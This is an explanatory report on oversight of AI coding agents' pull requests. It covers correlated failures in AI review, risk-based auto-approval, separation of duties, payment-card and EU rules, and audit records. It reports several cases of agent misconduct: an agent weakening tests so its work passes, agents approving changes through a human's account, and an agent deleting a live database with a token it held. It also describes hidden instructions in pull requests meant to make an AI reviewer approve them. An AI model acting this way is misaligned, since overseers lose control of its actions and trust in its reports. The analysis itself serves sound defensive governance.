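If two checks each miss 20% of faults (an assumed figure) and their misses are unrelated, 4% of faults get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% do. If they always miss the same faults, 20% get past both, and the second check catches nothing that the first one missed.

Nobody seems to have measured *r* for coding agents in real projects. Two copies of a model have learned from the same material and may misread an ambiguous ticket in the same way, which is a reason to expect *r* to be well above zero. But the reviewer starts afresh, often without the author's reasoning, and may notice something the author stopped looking for. The true value probably lies between the extremes and varies with the type of fault.

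The question matters because products often review their own work. In Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's data, Copilot reviewed 166,442 of its own pull requests, two thirds of all those with an AI review. Codex and other products reviewed Codex's work about equally often. Claude Code's pull requests nearly always had a reviewer from another product.

Copilot doesn't seem to review its own pull requests more leniently than those by other agents. It left an average of 2.35 comments on each of its own and 1.49 on each of the others. The pull requests in the two groups may differ in size and difficulty, though, and more comments don't mean that it found a larger share of the faults. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb cite laboratory studies in which models favoured text resembling their own, but that preference is different from failing to notice a bug.

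Choosing a reviewer from another company may help, but it doesn't guarantee a different model, because separate products can run on the same one. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb couldn't see which model produced each review, and they didn't know which pull requests contained real faults. They propose a controlled test in which researchers plant faults in realistic pull requests, then compare reviewers that use the same model as the coding agent, a related one and an unrelated one.

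Adding checks of a different kind may be safer than adding another model. RADAR's fixed rules block any change to excluded code, even if a language model rates it as harmless. Its two AI checks are less independent than they appear, because one of them, the Diff Risk Score, is also a language model. Paraspatki and colleagues describe it as a version of Meta's Llama trained on past changes. Tests are a more independent check, unless the agent wrote them.

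### The case for routing by risk

The main argument for letting AI approve the safest changes is that people would have more time to review the rest. In the earlier example, a developer reviewing 40 agent pull requests a day could spend only six minutes on each. If automated review handled 60%, about the share of eligible changes that RADAR approves, the remaining 16 would get 15 minutes each. The real gain would be smaller, because the changes handled automatically would mostly be quick to review anyway, and the harder ones may need more than 15 minutes.

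The case for automated review is stronger because agent pull requests rarely get careful human review otherwise. Many have no recorded review. In a repository where that is common, a cautious AI reviewer that refers doubtful cases to a person would probably be an improvement. The case is weaker for a team whose members already read everything.

Intercom adds that teams should ship small changes quickly, because these are easier to understand and undo. Its code reaches users an average of 12 minutes after a merge. This works well when a fault breaks a button, since somebody can revert the change, but reverting doesn't help if the fault has already leaked customers' data.

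This approach depends on identifying the risky changes, and even a good risk score misses many. In Adams and colleagues' example, a company that had people review only the riskiest 10% of changes would merge 40% of the incident-causing ones without human review. RADAR avoids some of these misses by approving low-risk changes only if they are also simple and come from sources with good records. Its incident rate suggests that this narrow selection works, but it doesn't show how the AI reviewer compares with a person.

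Teams also disagree about which changes are safe to approve without a human. Greptile never automatically approves changes to login systems, passwords, billing, database structure or public interfaces, but it suggests changes that affect only tests as good candidates for automatic approval. Meta, by contrast, blocks runbooks whose names contain "test", so that agents don't alter its testing systems without human oversight. Meta's caution seems justified for changes written by agents, because an agent that cheats by weakening a test may change only that test.

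### The case for a person on every change

A human reviewer can notice that a change is a bad idea even when the code works. An AI reviewer may accept a well-written feature that the company decided last week not to build, because nobody wrote that decision down. Human reviewers also know the project's unwritten rules. Many of the people Rahman and colleagues surveyed feared that agents' code might not fit those rules.

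Review also spreads knowledge of the code. If nobody reads thousands of small changes, engineers may no longer understand the program when it fails. Adams and colleagues believe the trade-off is favourable at Meta for now, because the changes RADAR handles differ from those people usually review, but they warn that this may change as RADAR handles more changes. They also note that engineers write better code when they expect a colleague to examine it. An agent doesn't have this incentive, though the person directing it might.

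AI reviewers can also be manipulated, because the author of a pull request could hide instructions to approve it in the text they read. RADAR and GreenLight reduce this danger by accepting changes only from employees, maintainers or approved automated sources. A public project that let an AI reviewer approve strangers' work would have much less protection.

These are good reasons to want a person to read each change, but requiring a person's approval may not ensure that this happens. At Bashi AI, for example, agents gave approvals. A team that insists on human review therefore has to make time for it, either by employing more reviewers or by having its agents write less code.

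Routing by risk is more realistic for most teams, provided they start with a narrow set of changes that are easy to undo. ryanvale suggests that Copilot first review pull requests without its approval counting, so that the team can compare its verdicts with those of human reviewers for each type of change. The team could then let Copilot's approvals count in one low-risk repository with reliable CI, while a named person remains responsible for each merge. The comparison is only useful if the human reviewers read the code carefully and don't see the AI's verdict first.

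## Who is answerable for an agent's changes, and what do rules require?

A person or a company has to answer for what a coding agent does, because the agent can't accept responsibility. But few binding rules require a person to read its code. The main security standard for card payments allows automated code review, and the European Union's rules on human oversight, which start to apply in December 2027, appear not to cover ordinary coding agents. Official advice is stricter and calls for a person to approve any action with serious consequences before an agent takes it.

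### Separation of duties

Companies have long divided sensitive jobs so that nobody controls one from start to finish. For example, one employee enters a payment and another releases it. Auditors call this separation of duties. In software, it means whoever writes a change shouldn't be the only one to approve it. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) gives two reasons for the principle: a second person may catch errors, and two people would have to collude to hide a fraud.

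When a developer asks Claude Code to change a shop's refund page, skims the result and merges it, only one person has taken part, although the developer could argue that the agent was the author and they were the approver. A dishonest developer could ask for a change that sends refunds to their own bank account and then approve it without having to deceive a colleague. GitHub's limits on who can approve a change prevent this only in repositories that require an approval.

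A company may instead have one Claude agent write the change and another review it. The reviewer may catch mistakes, although two copies of a model may miss the same ones. This arrangement is a weaker defence against fraud, because anyone who can edit the reviewer's instructions could get their own changes approved without a second person knowing. Buying the reviewer from another vendor doesn't prevent this if the same developer sets up both agents. To keep the duties separate, the company has to stop developers from changing the instructions of the agent that reviews their work, and name a person who answers for its approvals.

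### The payment card standard

Companies that handle card data are required to follow the payment card standard by contract, not by law. Under requirement 6.2.3, a company must have all custom software, meaning software it writes or commissions for its own use, reviewed for security flaws before release, and must correct any flaws found. The review can be manual, automated or both. Requirement 6.2.3.1 sets conditions on who does the review, but only if it is manual.

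| | Manual review | Automated review only |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer must be someone other than the author, with knowledge of secure coding | Yes | No such condition |
| Management must approve before release | Yes | No such condition in 6.2.3 |
| Every change to a live system must be tracked and authorised | Yes | Yes |

A manual review can therefore involve the author, a reviewer and a third person who is accountable for releases. A company that relies on an automated tool needs only the authorisation that the standard's separate section on change control requires. It seems odd that companies whose staff read the code face the stricter conditions. The current text dates from June 2024, when automated review mostly meant scanners that search for known types of flaw. This requirement doesn't mention AI reviewers, but they presumably count as automated processes.

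It is also unclear who the author is when an agent wrote the code. If the agent is the author, the developer who started it could serve as the independent reviewer. But the PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles* (2025) state that an AI system can't take on responsibility and that a single human should answer for its actions. If that person is the developer who ran the agent, somebody else should do the review. This reading is more sensible, since the other would let a developer meet the review requirement alone.

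The *AI Principles* are advice, apart from a reminder that a company using AI must still meet the standard. They advise against letting AI give management-level approvals and against fully automating the route from writing code to deploying it. AI may supply information for an approval decision and carry out the decision. For software patches, the Council accepts that a person could give anything from blanket approval to separate approval for each system, depending on the risk. A payment company could perhaps use the same approach for a narrow class of code changes, much as Meta's engineers approve a script once and then let its changes through. The Council announced more AI guidance in its *Press Releases* in October 2026.

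The standard separates the roles of people who work on test systems from those of people who work on live ones, so that only reviewed and approved changes go live. Where one person has to do several jobs, as in a small team, the company can instead use extra controls, such as separate accounts with different rights. Grazier's arrangement for Whelk is one such control, because agents can propose changes but the server rejects their merges. However, the same person still orders the work and approves it.

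### Financial reporting and the EU AI Act

In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting every year. The act doesn't prescribe code review, but auditors commonly check whether a programmer could change accounting software and put it into use without anyone else's approval, since such a change could alter the published figures. Meta keeps code covered by financial-reporting law out of its automatic approval system, so it evidently considers human review safer there.

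A company's legal duties under the EU AI Act depend on what it uses AI for. Human oversight is one of the duties for "high-risk" systems, according to Pinsent Masons' *Rules on 'high-risk' AI to be delayed under EU 'omnibus' deal*. Article 14 of the act requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, but does not require a person to approve every output. Euronews (2025) gives sorting CVs, marking school exams and assessing loan applications as examples of high-risk uses.

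Writing software isn't itself one of these uses. An agent that fixes bugs in an online shop would therefore appear to fall outside the oversight duty, even if it merges its own code. If an agent writes code for a system that assesses loans, the duty applies to the loan system, whose developer has to make it possible for people to oversee its decisions. A coding agent could become part of a high-risk system if a company also used it to screen job applicants, but that would be because of the screening rather than the coding.

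These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to the trade association Leaseurope.

### Voluntary standards and official advice

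SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a voluntary framework for showing that nobody has tampered with a piece of software. SLSA (2025) added a set of levels for how a project writes, reviews and manages its source code. Under its *Source requirements*, Level 2 requires a reliable history that links each change to whoever made it, Level 3 requires the organisation to enforce its own rules by technical means, and Level 4 requires review by two parties.

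It is hard to count a developer and the agent they instructed as two parties, for the same reason as in the refund example. The framework's records also depend on people not sharing their accounts. At Bashi AI, where agents approved changes through Manji's account, a tamper-resistant history would have proved only that the approvals came from that account.

In May 2026, six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint advice, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They want a person to approve high-impact actions in advance, particularly deleting critical records and resetting systems. They also want the people who design or run the system, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Atlassian gives the example of an agent that sorts security tickets into simple and complex ones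 and fixes the simple ones. This conflicts with the advice if a wrongly sorted ticket can lead to a high-impact change.

The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Using several agents may add little protection if they are copies of one model. The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Few companies that let agents work on a live product can be following this advice strictly, because an ordinary product includes login code and customer data.

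The Australian government has separate criteria for its own agencies. Its *Agentic AI addendum* allows either a "human in the loop", usually a person whose approval the agent needs, or a "human on the loop", who monitors the agent and can step in. Monitoring alone would have come too late at PocketOS. Under the addendum, agencies should also make human intervention possible for irreversible or high-risk actions and document who is accountable for an agent's decisions.

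In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still consulting on how to identify and authorise agents. In a February 2026 draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents, with software development and deployment as a possible test case. They asked how to link an agent's identity to that of the person who authorised its action, and how to keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

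NIST also plans to adapt its catalogue of security controls to single agents and to groups of agents. The project is now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, after a presidential order required federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The project page, updated on 20 October, lists both as proposed use cases but has no draft of either. For now, a company that wants detailed American guidance on recording agents' actions will have to work from general security standards.

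### Open-source and company policies

The Linux kernel project makes one person answer for each contribution. Its documentation page *AI Coding Assistants* forbids agents to add a "Signed-off-by" line, with which contributors certify that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The person who submits AI-generated code must review all of it, check the licensing, sign it off and take full responsibility. An agent that finds a bug may write and test a fix, but it "must never send anything itself". To follow these rules, an agent like MJ Rathbun, which opened its own pull request at matplotlib, would need a person to submit its work.

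The policy came out of a meeting of kernel maintainers in late 2025. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), they agreed on human accountability and disclosure of AI tools, and that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome. Sasha Levin, who had pushed for the policy, promised to write it down but did not commit to enforcing it. Like an approval on GitHub, a sign-off doesn't prove that anyone read the code. Whether a second person reads it depends on the maintainers who decide whether to accept the change.

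The Linux kernel project has kept its rule on responsibility but has asked for less and less disclosure. It first asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line with the agent's name and the model's version. By September 2026, the line needed only "LLM", followed by any specialised analysis tools. The November version of the documentation page doesn't mention the line. Researchers who count agents' work by these lines may find fewer of them in the kernel even if its developers use agents more.

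Some companies have a rule much like the kernel's. The PCI Security Standards Council's *The AI Exchange* describes one at atsec, an information security company, where the responsible employee must review AI-generated material, including code, in detail before using it. Amazon's rule after the Kiro outage requires a second reviewer, while Vercel lets an agent merge many changes without human review. A company can still name someone to answer for changes that nobody reviews. At Vercel, that might be whoever decides which kinds of change the agent may merge.

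### Who pays for the damage

The person who answers for a change may not be the one who pays for the harm it does. An employee may have to explain why an agent deleted a database, while the employer bears the cost. The standards and advice described above don't cover how to divide that cost between a company and its suppliers, although the cyber agencies advise organisations to define legal accountability in their own policies.

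The PocketOS deletion shows why responsibility can be hard to divide. Crane had created the powerful token, Cursor supplied the agent's software, Anthropic supplied the model, and Railway's API deleted the volume without a delay, so each could point to something another had done. The car rental firms that lost their bookings were PocketOS's customers and would probably have turned to it first, regardless of how much it could then recover from its suppliers.

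How much a company could recover would depend on contracts and local law. Software contracts commonly cap what the vendor must pay and exclude lost business. Before giving an agent access to live systems, a company should check whether the terms of the model's developer, the agent's vendor and the hosting company include such limits or make the customer responsible for checking the agent's work. A signed approval won't shift the loss to a vendor, and may help the vendor argue that the customer accepted the change.

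### What a usable record contains

After something goes wrong, investigators need to trace the damage back to a decision that a person made. GitHub's ordinary records often aren't enough, because they cover the code and the accounts but not the run that produced them. A more useful record would answer these questions:

| Question | What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | The agent's own identity, with the product and the model version | Claude Code's work can look like its user's |
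| On whose instruction? | The original request, and the person or automated rule behind it | A rule that somebody wrote months ago may have started the run |
| With which credential? | An identifier for the key or token, its rights and its owner | Nobody notices that the agent used a token it found in an unrelated file |
| What did it do? | Commands and requests to other systems, with their results | The pull request omits emails, purchases and deletions |
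| Who approved it? | The person, the exact version they approved, and whether an agent submitted the approval | An agent's approval looks like a person's |

The first and third questions are easiest to answer if each agent has its own credentials, as both the PCI Security Standards Council and the cyber agencies recommend. The company can then also cut off one agent without locking out its user. If an agent starts other agents, the record has to show which agent passed on which rights. Otherwise, the company may only be able to trace a change back to an agent that no person instructed.

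The Council also suggests logging the agent's inputs and reasoning where possible. The inputs show what the user asked for and any hostile text the agent read. The reasoning is weaker evidence of what led to an action. The logged commands and the receiving system's own log are more reliable, and a company can compare them with the agent's final report to find steps the report omits.

An agent that can delete a database may also be able to delete the log. The cyber agencies therefore recommend giving agents no means of changing logs and having a person review every request to delete one before it is carried out. They acknowledge that full logs of long runs are large, repetitive and hard to search. A company could keep the commands, credentials and approvals for a long time and discard most of the text sooner. It should also keep passwords and customers' data out of the log, which would otherwise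 become another target for thieves.

The approval is the hardest part to record honestly. At Bashi AI, one extra field on each approval would have separated Manji's personal decisions from the agents'. In a second field, reviewers could state whether they read every changed line, some of them, or only an AI's summary. Reviewers could still tick the wrong box, but if one admits to reading only the summary, the company has a reason to have someone else read the code before it goes live.
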